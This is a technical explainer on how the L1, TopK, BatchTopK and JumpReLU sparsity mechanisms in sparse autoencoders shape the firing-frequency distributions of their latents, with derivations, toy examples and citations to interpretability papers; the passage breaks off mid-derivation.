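# How L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU sparsity mechanisms shape the firing rates of sparse autoencoder latents

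## What is a latent frequency distribution and how is it measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger neural network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, which is off for most of a text and on for some of it. A latent's firing frequency is the share of text for which it is on. The SAE's frequency distribution is a histogram of the firing frequencies of all its latents.

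People use the histogram to check whether training went well. Its shape depends on the language model and the text, but also on the rule that keeps most latents off. Four such rules are in wide use: an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Because the rule affects the shape, the histogram is not necessarily an accurate count of the common and rare concepts in the language model. Nobody can separate the rule's influence from that of the model and text by comparing the histogram with the model's true concepts, because no list of those concepts exists.

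### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the model's activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one of these numbers, a neuron in a small model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as its own direction in the space of activations, and the overlap between directions does little harm as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

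An SAE is an attempt to undo this. It has more latents than the activation vector has entries (4,096 latents for 512 neurons in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues study most closely), and something in its design or its training keeps the number of active latents small. Write x for the activation vector on one token. The encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation, and an activation function σ then turns most of these numbers into zeros:

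z = Wx + b  (pre-activations)

f = σ(z)  (activation values)

Each row of the matrix W is the encoder direction of one latent, and b is a vector of offsets. In the simplest SAEs σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from whatever is left:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and c is another offset. Some versions subtract c from x before the encoder, which makes no difference to anything below. Training adjusts W, b, c and the decoder directions over millions or billions of tokens to make a loss small:

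loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. TopK and BatchTopK omit S because their activation functions already limit the number of active latents. Some methods add another term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, distinguishes an encoder view of an SAE (which inputs switch a latent on, and how strongly) from a decoder view (which directions the SAE has learned). Firing frequency belongs wholly to the encoder view, so two SAEs could have identical decoder directions but very different frequency histograms.

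### Firing frequency and the number of active latents

A latent fires on a token when its activation value is above zero. Its firing frequency pᵢ is the number of tokens on which it fires divided by the number of tokens in the sample. Bricken and colleagues call this feature density, and they introduced the practice of plotting it for all latents on a logarithmic scale. They used the plot to see how many latents the SAE had recovered and how rare the rarest were, and found both to be decent proxies for quality when comparing training runs.

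One of the histograms from Bricken and colleagues has two humps. Almost all the latents in the right hump, around a frequency of 10⁻⁵, made sense to a human reader, but almost none of those in the left hump, around 10⁻⁷, did. They concluded that the left hump appears to be an artifact of training the SAE rather than a property of the language model, so the question of how the method affects the histogram dates back to the first histograms.

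Part of the answer is plain arithmetic. Picture a table with one row per token and one column per latent, and a tick wherever a latent fires. Adding up a row gives the number of latents active on that token, which the literature calls L0. Adding up a column and dividing by the number of tokens gives that latent's firing frequency. The ticks are the same whichever way one adds them, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M = mean L0

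where M is the number of latents, also known as the width of the SAE. Dividing both sides by M gives the mean of the histogram: mean L0 over width. With a mean L0 of 100 and 131,072 latents, the average latent fires on a share of 0.00076 of tokens, or about one in 1,300. This holds for every SAE and every text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses it to check an implementation: 32 active latents out of 4,096 should give a mean of 0.0078, and the measured mean matched.

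Choosing an SAE's width and number of active latents therefore also sets the mean of the histogram, before the SAE has seen any data. He et al. train SAEs of two widths on the same language model and aim for 50 active latents per token at both. The mean is about 0.0015 for the SAEs with 32,768 latents and 0.0004 for those with 131,072, and the whole histogram is further left for the wider SAEs.

Mean L0 does not determine how widely firing rates are spread across latents. In an SAE with 1,000 latents and a mean L0 of 10, the mean firing rate is 1%. All the latents could fire on 1% of tokens, or ten could fire on half of all tokens while the other 990 fire on about 0.5%. In a set of 2025 research notes from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a penalty that counts active latents is exactly proportional to the mean of the histogram and does not depend on its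 spread. If a few very frequent latents help reconstruction, the SAE can use them without incurring a larger penalty for the same mean.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) compares two BatchTopK SAEs, one trained with an extra term, and must rule out a change in firing rates as the explanation for its results. Both SAEs average 64 active latents per token by construction, so the identity implies that their mean frequencies are equal. The distributions could still differ in shape, so the paper also counts firings over 35 million tokens and compares the two distributions directly.

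Researchers can know the true distribution in advance if they use artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from about 16,000 known features with base firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, which give a true mean L0 of 34. For a real language model, the true frequencies and the true L0 are unknown.

### What alters the histogram before any choice of method

To measure the distribution, one runs the language model over a sample of text, passes its activations through the trained SAE and counts how often each latent fires. Papers differ in several conventions for this measurement.

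Firing frequencies range from above 0.1 to below one in a million, so a histogram with a linear axis would squeeze nearly all latents into the first bar. On a logarithmic axis, the histogram is often bell-shaped. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that the logarithm of firing frequency was roughly Gaussian. The mean frequency of such a distribution lies well to the right of its peak. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, the mean is about 14 times the frequency at the peak, so an SAE with a mean frequency of 0.00076 would peak near 0.00005. Small bumps at the right edge affect mean L0 more than their height suggests. Latents that never fired can't be placed on the axis because zero has no logarithm, so a plot has to drop them or give them an arbitrary position.

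Sample size limits how low a firing rate can be measured. If a latent fires on one token in a million and its firings are independent, it has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, a 37% chance in a million and almost no chance in ten million. Real firings are clustered, which makes them easier to miss. Papers also use different sample sizes to define a dead latent. He and colleagues call a latent inactive if it does not fire in 100,000 tokens. The text-to-speech paper uses a million tokens, Gao and colleagues use ten million, and *SynthSAEBench* uses its whole evaluation set, whatever the size. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at one token in ten million and measure over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 10.24 million tokens, so a latent that fires once still counts as dead. A latent that fires on one token in a million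 would usually be dead by He and colleagues' definition and alive by the one in *Jumping Ahead*, so counts of dead latents from different papers are hardly comparable.

The cut-off at the high-frequency end is more settled. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and most recent work uses the same cut-off. The choice can still change how SAEs compare. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a clear gap between two types of SAE when they counted latents above 10%, but mixed results when they counted those above 1%. The 2023 paper's term "high density cluster" can also mislead, because it refers to a peak around 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times below the 10% cut-off.

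A latent counts as firing when its activation is above a cut-off, which is usually zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead uses a small positive cut-off so that faint activations do not count. This lowers the measured frequency of a ReLU latent, whose activations can take any value down to zero. The measured frequency of a JumpReLU latent does not change as long as the cut-off is below that latent's threshold.

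A latent's measured frequency also depends on the treatment of special tokens, the markers that software inserts at the start and end of a text. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position are more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAE uses very few latents for the opening marker. A latent that fired only on that marker would have a frequency of 0.8% in the 128-token sequences that Bussmann and colleagues used, and 0.1% in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude special tokens from the count, so by their measure it would be dead. Sequence length also affects the frequency of latents that track position, such as one in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues that fires more and more towards the end of a 64-token context.

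The choice of text probably affects a latent's measured firing frequency most. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, so the latent cannot fire on more than about 0.16% of tokens overall. On an Arabic newspaper it would very likely count as dense. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes each latent's firing frequency separately for each language to pick out the latents whose firing is concentrated in one. The text can also differ within a single paper. Sun and colleagues took the frequencies for one family of SAEs from the website Neuronpedia and measured those of another on 100 million tokens of C4, a web corpus, although they had trained the second family on a different corpus. These differences may do little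 harm for a cut-off as coarse as 10%, but they could distort the rare end of the histogram.

### Four rules on the same numbers

The four rules differ in how they get from pre-activations to a few active latents.

- **L1 penalty:** the SAE uses a ReLU, and the loss includes λ times the sum of all activation values, so training pushes every value down and the weak ones end up at zero.
- **TopK:** the SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.
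- **BatchTopK:** the SAE keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in a batch of n tokens, however they fall among the tokens.
- **JumpReLU:** each latent has its own learned threshold, and a pre-activation above the threshold passes unchanged while one below it becomes zero.

A toy example shows what these rules do to firing frequencies when nothing else changes. Take five latents, A to E, and four tokens, with these pre-activations:

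| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Latent A has a moderate value on every token. The others are zero on half the tokens and sometimes very high. A ReLU with no penalty would keep all twelve positive values, three per token. Suppose the target is a mean L0 of two, which requires removing four of the twelve firings.

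| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Active latents on tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4, 3, 2, 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 5 for A and 0.5 for the rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| L1-style shift of 3.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |

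In every row below the first, the frequencies sum to two and average 0.4, as the identity requires, but the distributions have different shapes. Latent A is the most frequent latent under BatchTopK, tied with B and E under TopK, and dead under JumpReLU.

TopK discards D's value of 7 on token 1, because B and C are higher, but keeps D's value of 1 on token 3, where there is little else to keep. BatchTopK keeps the eight largest values in the whole table, so it keeps D's 7 and drops its 1. It also favours A, whose steady values of just over 3 are larger than the other latents' values on tokens where those latents are weak.

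The JumpReLU row depends entirely on the thresholds, which were chosen by hand here to keep A from firing. A threshold of 3.05 for every latent would have given the same firings as BatchTopK. In a real SAE, training sets the thresholds, and their final values have to be measured.

The last row imitates an L1 penalty by subtracting 3.05 from every pre-activation before the ReLU. This produces the same firings as BatchTopK but with smaller values. B's 9 becomes 5.95, and A's three surviving values become 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a similar picture to explain shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of activation values that comes with an L1 penalty. Shrinkage also makes the measured frequency more sensitive to the cut-off above which a latent counts as firing. If the cut-off were 0.1 instead of zero, A's frequency would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 in this row but stay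 at 0.75 in the BatchTopK row.

BatchTopK makes firing rates harder to measure because whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. In the table, removing token 1 leaves three tokens, so the rule keeps the six largest values, and E's value of 2 on token 2 now survives even though token 2 has not changed. To remove this dependence, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule after training with a single threshold for all latents, which they set by averaging the smallest surviving value from each of a number of batches. *MetaSAEs* instead fits a separate threshold for each latent on 5 million tokens, so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the batch rule. Before evaluating their TopK SAEs, He and colleagues also convert them to a threshold. A published histogram for a "TopK" or "BatchTopK" SAE may therefore come from a different rule than the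 one used in training.

The table isolates the effect of the selection rule by holding the pre-activations fixed, but training changes them. Under TopK, dropping D's 7 on token 1 would leave a large reconstruction error, and training would change the encoder and decoder directions to reduce it. Under JumpReLU, if A never fired, a nearly constant component of the activations would have no latent, and the decoder's offset c could take over much of it. The histogram of a trained SAE therefore reflects both the selection rule and how the weights adapted to it.

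## How does an L1 penalty change which latents fire?

The toy example imitated an L1 penalty by subtracting the same amount from every pre-activation. A calculation with a single latent shows why the penalty has this effect.

### Soft and hard thresholding

Suppose a concept is present on a token with strength a, and one latent represents it with a decoder direction of length one. If the latent's activation value is f, the squared reconstruction error is (a − f)² and the L1 penalty adds λf. The best value of f minimises

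(a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

The slope of this expression is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. When a is below λ/2 that would make f negative, so the best allowed value is zero. Together:

f = max(0, a − λ/2)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The latent stays off when the concept's strength is below λ/2, and when it fires, its value is too low by λ/2. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give an example in which λ = 1, the concept's strength is 1, and the SAE outputs 1/2. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derive the same rule in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and add that a concept whose strength never reaches the threshold disappears from the SAE.

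An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss whenever the latent fires, whatever its value. The loss is a² if the latent stays off and λ if it takes the value a, which is its best nonzero value. Firing therefore gives the lower loss when a exceeds √λ, so f equals a when a is above √λ and zero when a is below it. This rule, called hard thresholding, removes weak activations and leaves strong ones at their full value.

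With λ = 2 for the L1 penalty and λ = 1 for the L0 penalty, both thresholds are 1. Strengths of 0.9, 1.1 and 5 become 0, 0.1 and 4 under L1, and 0, 1.1 and 5 under L0. The latent fires on the same inputs under both penalties, so its firing frequency is the same. If every latent worked in isolation, an L0 penalty with the right λ for each latent could reproduce the L1 histogram of firing frequencies.

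Latents interact because their directions overlap. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) connects the one-latent rule to the full SAE by showing that the first step of a standard iterative algorithm for finding sparse codes has the form of an SAE encoder. The step ends in a ReLU with an offset under an L1 penalty, a JumpReLU under an L0 penalty, and TopK under a hard limit of k active latents. (The paper's thresholds are λ for L1 and √(2λ) for L0 because it halves the squared error.) A single step only approximates the best code when directions overlap, so training has to compensate for the error.

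### What each latent costs

Averaged over all tokens, the penalty on a latent depends on its firing frequency pᵢ and on mᵢ, its mean value when active:

L1 cost = λpᵢmᵢ

L0 cost = λpᵢ

Three invented latents show the difference, with costs in units of λ:

| Latent | Firing frequency | Mean active value | L1 cost | L0 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Frequent and weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
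| Frequent and strong | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |

The L1 penalty is by far the largest for the latent that fires both often and strongly. For the frequent but weak latent, the penalty is no larger than for the rare one, although it fires 200 times as often. An L0 penalty would be 200 times as large for the frequent but weak latent as for the rare one. An L1 penalty therefore does little to discourage faint, frequent firings, and a histogram that includes everything above zero counts them the same as strong firings.

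An isolated latent that fires at strength m removes about m² of squared error each time, so its L1 penalty per unit of error removed is roughly λ/m, however often it fires. The L1 and L0 penalties have different effects mainly when different sets of firings could reconstruct the same vector. For example, a value of 3 along some direction could come from one latent at 3, or from thirty latents with that same direction at 0.1 each. The L1 penalty is 3λ either way, but the L0 penalty is thirty times higher for the thirty latents.

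An L1 penalty only loosely determines the number of firings. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of Anthropic research notes, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues mention training twice as long with half as many latents. Reconstruction error and total activation changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%. Since L0 is the number of latents times their mean firing frequency, the mean frequency must have risen by 40% (0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4).

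The same notes list total activation and L0 at several values of λ, and dividing total activation by L0 gives the average size of a firing. In SAEs on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to) of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut mean L0 from 82 to 9, but total activation only from 30 to 13. The average firing therefore grew from about 0.37 to 1.44, even though a higher λ shrinks activations more. Most of the firings that disappeared must have been weak, as soft thresholding predicts.

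*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tests more directly what happens when the loss penalizes the magnitude of latent values. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction carries most of the variance of the activations (97% in GPT-2). A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component from one latent that points along it, or from several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. TopK permits both equally, as long as the number of latents fits within k. An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, because latents at 60 degrees to the direction contribute only half their value along it, so their values must add up to twice the single latent's value.

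Delisle and Tan added an L1 term to TopK SAEs and trained each version from five random starts. At the highest weight, mean L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, so the mean firing rate barely changed, and reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. But the most important latents changed. Among the 50 whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions, the share with a close match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of partly aligned latents also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, so the penalty did not simply merge them into one, as one might expect from the argument about angles. These results compare the latents' directions, not their firing frequencies, so they don't show how the shape of the histogram changed.

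### Why a plain ReLU fires too often

A ReLU latent has a single offset, its encoder bias, which sets both the threshold above which the latent fires and the zero point from which its activation is measured. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate why this is a problem with a concept that is present on half of all tokens. Activations measured along the latent's encoder direction average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the concept is present, and 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when it is absent. The spread when it is absent comes from other concepts with overlapping directions.

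If the latent fires above 0, its values are correct on average when the concept is present. But it also fires on half of the tokens where the concept is absent, so it fires on 75% of tokens when the concept's true frequency is 50%. Lowering the bias can raise the firing point to 1. The latent then fires on only 16% of the tokens without the concept, and its overall frequency drops to 57%. However, the lower bias also subtracts 1 from its values, so a typical 2 becomes a 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but also doubles the spread. A latent with a threshold separate from its bias could fire only above 1 and still output 2.

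The distortion is much worse for a rare concept. If the concept occurred on 1% of tokens with the same noise, a latent that fires above 0 would be active on about half of all tokens. It would count as dense, and nearly all of its firings would be noise. A false firing of 0.05 adds almost nothing to an L1 penalty, while a bias low enough to prevent it would shrink every true firing. Real noise may well be smaller relative to the signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and caution that the toy model is untested, but they suspect that something like it explains why many latents are easy to interpret at high values and noisy near zero.

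Gao and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small. They built simple token patterns to predict when each latent fires. At similar L0, the patterns predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false predictions. They take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings, although the patterns can only capture very simple behaviour.

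### Rescaling the decoder and reviving dead latents

An L1 penalty on activation values can be lowered without changing which latents fire. Halving a latent's values and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves the penalty on that latent, but leaves the product fᵢdᵢ, and therefore the reconstruction, unchanged. Training could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero, and λ would no longer limit how many latents fire. An L0 penalty doesn't have this problem because it only counts firings. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) lists this problem and shrinkage among the drawbacks of L1.

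Bricken and colleagues closed it by holding every decoder direction at length one. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and put them into the penalty instead:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Rescaling leaves this sum unchanged, because dividing fᵢ by a constant multiplies ‖dᵢ‖ by the same constant. After training, Anthropic converts the SAE to an equivalent one with unit-length directions, which changes the scale of the activations but not which latents fire.

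The L1 penalty also affects the far left of the histogram. It pushes activation values down, and a latent whose pre-activation has become negative on every token always outputs zero. The slope of the ReLU is also zero there, so the latent's encoder weights get no gradient from the reconstruction error and it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling, which means periodically giving dead latents new weights during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also resampled latents that fired extremely rarely, and after each round they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised it again over 1,000 steps. They report that resampling increased L0 and made settings harder to compare. The 2024 Anthropic recipe has no resampling and leaves fewer than 1% of latents dead. This can't be attributed to the new penalty alone, because the recipe differs from the 2023 one in several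 other ways, including the initial weights and a λ that starts at zero, and Anthropic did not test every change separately.

Latent death can shift the histogram more than the choice of λ does. Two of the L1 SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on layer 20 of Gemma-7B have the same width (196,608 latents), the same learning rate and similar mean L0 (25.2 and 27.8). But 3.1% of latents are alive in the first SAE, compared with 88.4% in the second. Dividing L0 by the number of live latents gives mean firing frequencies of about 0.0041 and 0.00016, a 26-fold difference. The first SAE had the weaker penalty, so a strong penalty does not explain the deaths, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues call unpredictable.

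Wright and Sharkey plotted how often the latents of L1 SAEs fired over 100 million tokens on the small language model Pythia-70M. When sorted from lowest to highest, the firing frequencies jump almost vertically in the middle for every layer except the last. Fine-tuning barely changed the latents below the jump, which Wright and Sharkey treat as dead. Only 6 to 422 of the 2,048 latents in each layer never fired at all, so counting only those would miss some of the latents below the jump.

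### How large is the shrinkage?

If shrinkage is real, an SAE's reconstructions should be shorter than the original vectors. Wright and Sharkey found that they were 84% to 89% of the original length in five of the six layers, with almost no loss in the last. Shorter reconstructions alone don't prove shrinkage, because an imperfect SAE without any bias also produces somewhat short vectors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues correct for this by finding the single factor 1/γ that minimises the error when it multiplies all reconstructions, so γ = 1 means no bias. For their L1 SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.88 at a mean L0 of 28 and 0.77 at a mean L0 of 10.

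Gao and colleagues froze the set of active latents on each token and then searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. The best values were higher than the originals on average for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated this on an artificial model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. At about four active latents, the search raised the L1 SAE's values by 22.5% and lowered the TopK SAE's by 0.05%. It also removed 91% of the L1 SAE's squared error and 65% of the TopK SAE's. The TopK values were therefore also far from optimal, but they weren't systematically low.

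*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a loss of similar size, up to about 25%, for plain L1 SAEs on a real language model, Pythia-70M, at a mean L0 of about 22.

Shrinkage also varies with firing frequency, which the one-latent formula does not predict, since it subtracts λ/2 from every firing regardless of how often the latent fires. Wright and Sharkey tested this by giving each latent a scaling factor and fine-tuning only the factors and the decoder, without a penalty, so that the same latents kept firing on the same tokens. Weak latents needed larger factors, as the formula predicts, but so did frequent ones. The factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of frequency, and 0.65 after controlling for strength. Latents that fire often and weakly had shrunk the most. Wright and Sharkey do not settle on a cause,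 but the formula may fail for frequent latents because it assumes that latents barely interfere with each other, and a frequent latent is active alongside many others.

Chaudhry and colleagues try to fix the L1 penalty by giving a smaller penalty weight to latents with a high average activation. They measure this with a running average over all tokens, which is the product pᵢmᵢ from the penalty formula. With their exponent of one half, a latent with 100 times the average activation of another receives 10 times the penalty instead of 100 times, within limits. They also add a small penalty on squared activations. On Pythia-70M with about 128 active latents, the most active tenth of the latents accounted for 48% of total activation, compared with 86% in a TopK SAE.

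They attribute the more even spread to heavier penalties on very active latents, but their formula penalizes those latents less. The squared penalty might be responsible, since it does grow faster for strong activations. The TopK SAE was also at a disadvantage because it lacked the auxiliary loss that normally keeps its latents alive. Total activation combines frequency with strength, so the figures don't directly show how often latents fire. The SAE with the more even spread reconstructed less well, explaining 85% of the variance compared with 90%.

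### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an L1 SAE detects which concepts are present and estimates how strong they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the two tasks in the Gated SAE, which gives each latent a gate pre-activation and a magnitude pre-activation. The latent fires when the gate pre-activation is above zero, and its value is then the ReLU of the magnitude pre-activation. Both use the same encoder direction with separate scales and offsets, so the pair is equivalent to a single pre-activation with its own threshold.

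An on-off gate has no useful slope, so gradient descent can't train it directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss. One is an L1 penalty on the positive part of each gate pre-activation. The other is the error of a second reconstruction, made from those gate values with a frozen copy of the decoder, which prevents the penalty from closing every gate. The penalty still shrinks the gate values, but the main reconstruction does not use their magnitudes.

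The L1 term thus still controls which latents fire. The penalty on a latent is now λ times its frequency times its mean gate value, plus a small contribution from tokens where the gate is open but the magnitude is zero. A latent that fires often still receives a small penalty if its gate values are small. The design removes the bias from the activation values, but it doesn't penalize every firing equally.

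Gated SAEs correct the shrinkage in activation values. At a mean L0 of 10 on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 1.00 for the Gated SAE and 0.77 for the L1 SAE. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction at many of the sites tested, even though the L1 SAEs had 50% more latents to equalise training compute. At equal width, halving L0 halves the mean firing frequency. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the gated design as a common baseline.

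Correcting shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 SAE for a one-layer model, froze its directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE, so the Gated SAE must have learned better directions. They also acknowledge that L1 SAEs have many weak firings that raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Pruning these after training might close part of the gap with little extra compute.

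### Thresholds added after training

Gao and colleagues took trained ReLU SAEs and replaced the activation function with either TopK or a single fixed threshold below which every value becomes zero. In some cases, training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying the threshold gave better reconstruction than training with a stronger penalty to a similar L0.

Soft thresholding explains why this can happen. A strong penalty removes weak firings by lowering all activations, whereas a threshold added afterwards removes them without changing the rest. The strong penalty may also harm the decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced their SAEs' encoders with a search algorithm that picked the active latents for each decoder. With 30 latents allowed per token, the best L1 decoder came from an SAE trained to a mean L0 of about 100 active latents per token.

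The frequency histogram of an L1 SAE therefore depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold affects some latents more than others. For example, two latents might both fire on 15% of tokens, with exponentially distributed values that average 0.2 for one and 2 for the other. A threshold of 0.5 cuts the weak latent to 1.2% and the strong one to 11.7%. Only the strong latent is still dense, although the SAE's weights have not changed.

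Reconstruction error isn't enough to decide which version to report. Gao and colleagues found that, for SAEs trained with a ReLU, TopK and a fixed threshold gave almost the same error at every L0. But the same latents can fire at different rates under the two methods even when the mean L0 is the same, as they did in the toy example.

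## What changes when the number of active latents is fixed for each token or for each batch?

An L1 penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly, through its coefficient λ. TopK fixes the number at k for every token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Neither TopK nor BatchTopK has a sparsity penalty in its loss to push activation values down.

### TopK

Gao and colleagues took TopK from the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. For each token, the decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the k largest pre-activations, and training minimises only the squared reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in case one of the k values is negative, but this almost never happens for reasonable k.

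In a TopK SAE, the cut-off for each token lies just below its k-th largest pre-activation, so it varies by token. Gao and colleagues note that a TopK SAE without encoder offsets is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold is set on each token so that exactly k latents fire.

On any one token, only the k active latents receive a gradient from the reconstruction error. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32, that is one latent in 4,096. A latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient and tends to stay off. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which has 16 million.

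AuxK works on the part of the activation vector that the live latents fail to rebuild, e = x − x̂. Among the latents that have not fired for some 10 million tokens, it takes the 512 with the largest pre-activations and decodes them on their own, which gives a vector ê. The full loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α typically 1/32

In the version that *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, e stays fixed while this second term is minimised, so its gradient reaches only the dead latents and their decoder directions. These latents learn to predict the remaining error until some of them rank high enough to fire again. This adds about 10% more computation.

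AuxK also affects the far left of the histogram. A latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens counts as dead during training, so AuxK changes its directions even if it represents a real but extremely rare concept. Gao and colleagues call 10⁻⁷ the minimum frequency "in some sense", though they add that α may be small enough to let some latents stay below it. This floor depends on the definition of a dead latent. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of 10 million for a language model and 400,000 for an image model, which would put the floors at 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ respectively.

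AuxK does not help latents that still fire, but only rarely. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, argues that many of these latents are "dying", meaning that they get few updates because they fire rarely, so they remain of little use and fire even less. As evidence, Ayonrinde fits a Zipf curve to the SAEs that Gao and colleagues published. On this curve, a latent's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The curve fits well overall (R² = 0.982), but the rarest latents fire less than it predicts.

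That shortfall depends on the choice of curve. On a logarithmic axis, a Zipf histogram keeps rising through the rarest latent, whereas the roughly Gaussian shape that Gao and colleagues report falls off on the left. The "dying" latents may simply be the left side of that Gaussian. The fit alone can't show whether they are badly trained or represent rare concepts.

### What a fixed count does to firing frequencies

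Under TopK, a latent fires only if it ranks among the top k latents on that token. In the four-token example, this rule discarded a 7 and kept a 1. If k is 32, a token that needs only 10 latents still has 22 weak ones firing, and a token that needs 50 loses 18.

Gao and colleagues list TopK's fixed count per token as a limitation and would prefer to constrain the average count. They also have some evidence that tokens need different numbers of latents. Reconstruction gets worse towards the end of the context, and they suspect that this is because later tokens contain more concepts. The first position is by far the easiest to reconstruct, yet it also gets k latents.

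Both effects seem to show up in the three most frequent latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The first two track position in the context and fire on about 40% and 35% of tokens. Gao and colleagues think TopK is probably cutting off these latents' lower values, which would make the measured frequencies too low.

The third latent has a value of about 14.7 on the first token of each context. First tokens make up one token in 64, or 1.6%, but the latent fires on about 30% of all tokens. Most of its firings are much weaker, fall on later tokens and look uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that they are interference from other directions. TopK sets no minimum value for a firing, so interference counts as one whenever it ranks among the top k. A fixed threshold of 10 would probably reduce the latent's firing rate to around 1.6%, and it would no longer count as dense.

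A fixed count also makes the latents depend on each other. Let aᵢ be 1 when latent i fires and 0 otherwise. The sum of all the aᵢ is k on every token, so its variance is zero:

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = 0

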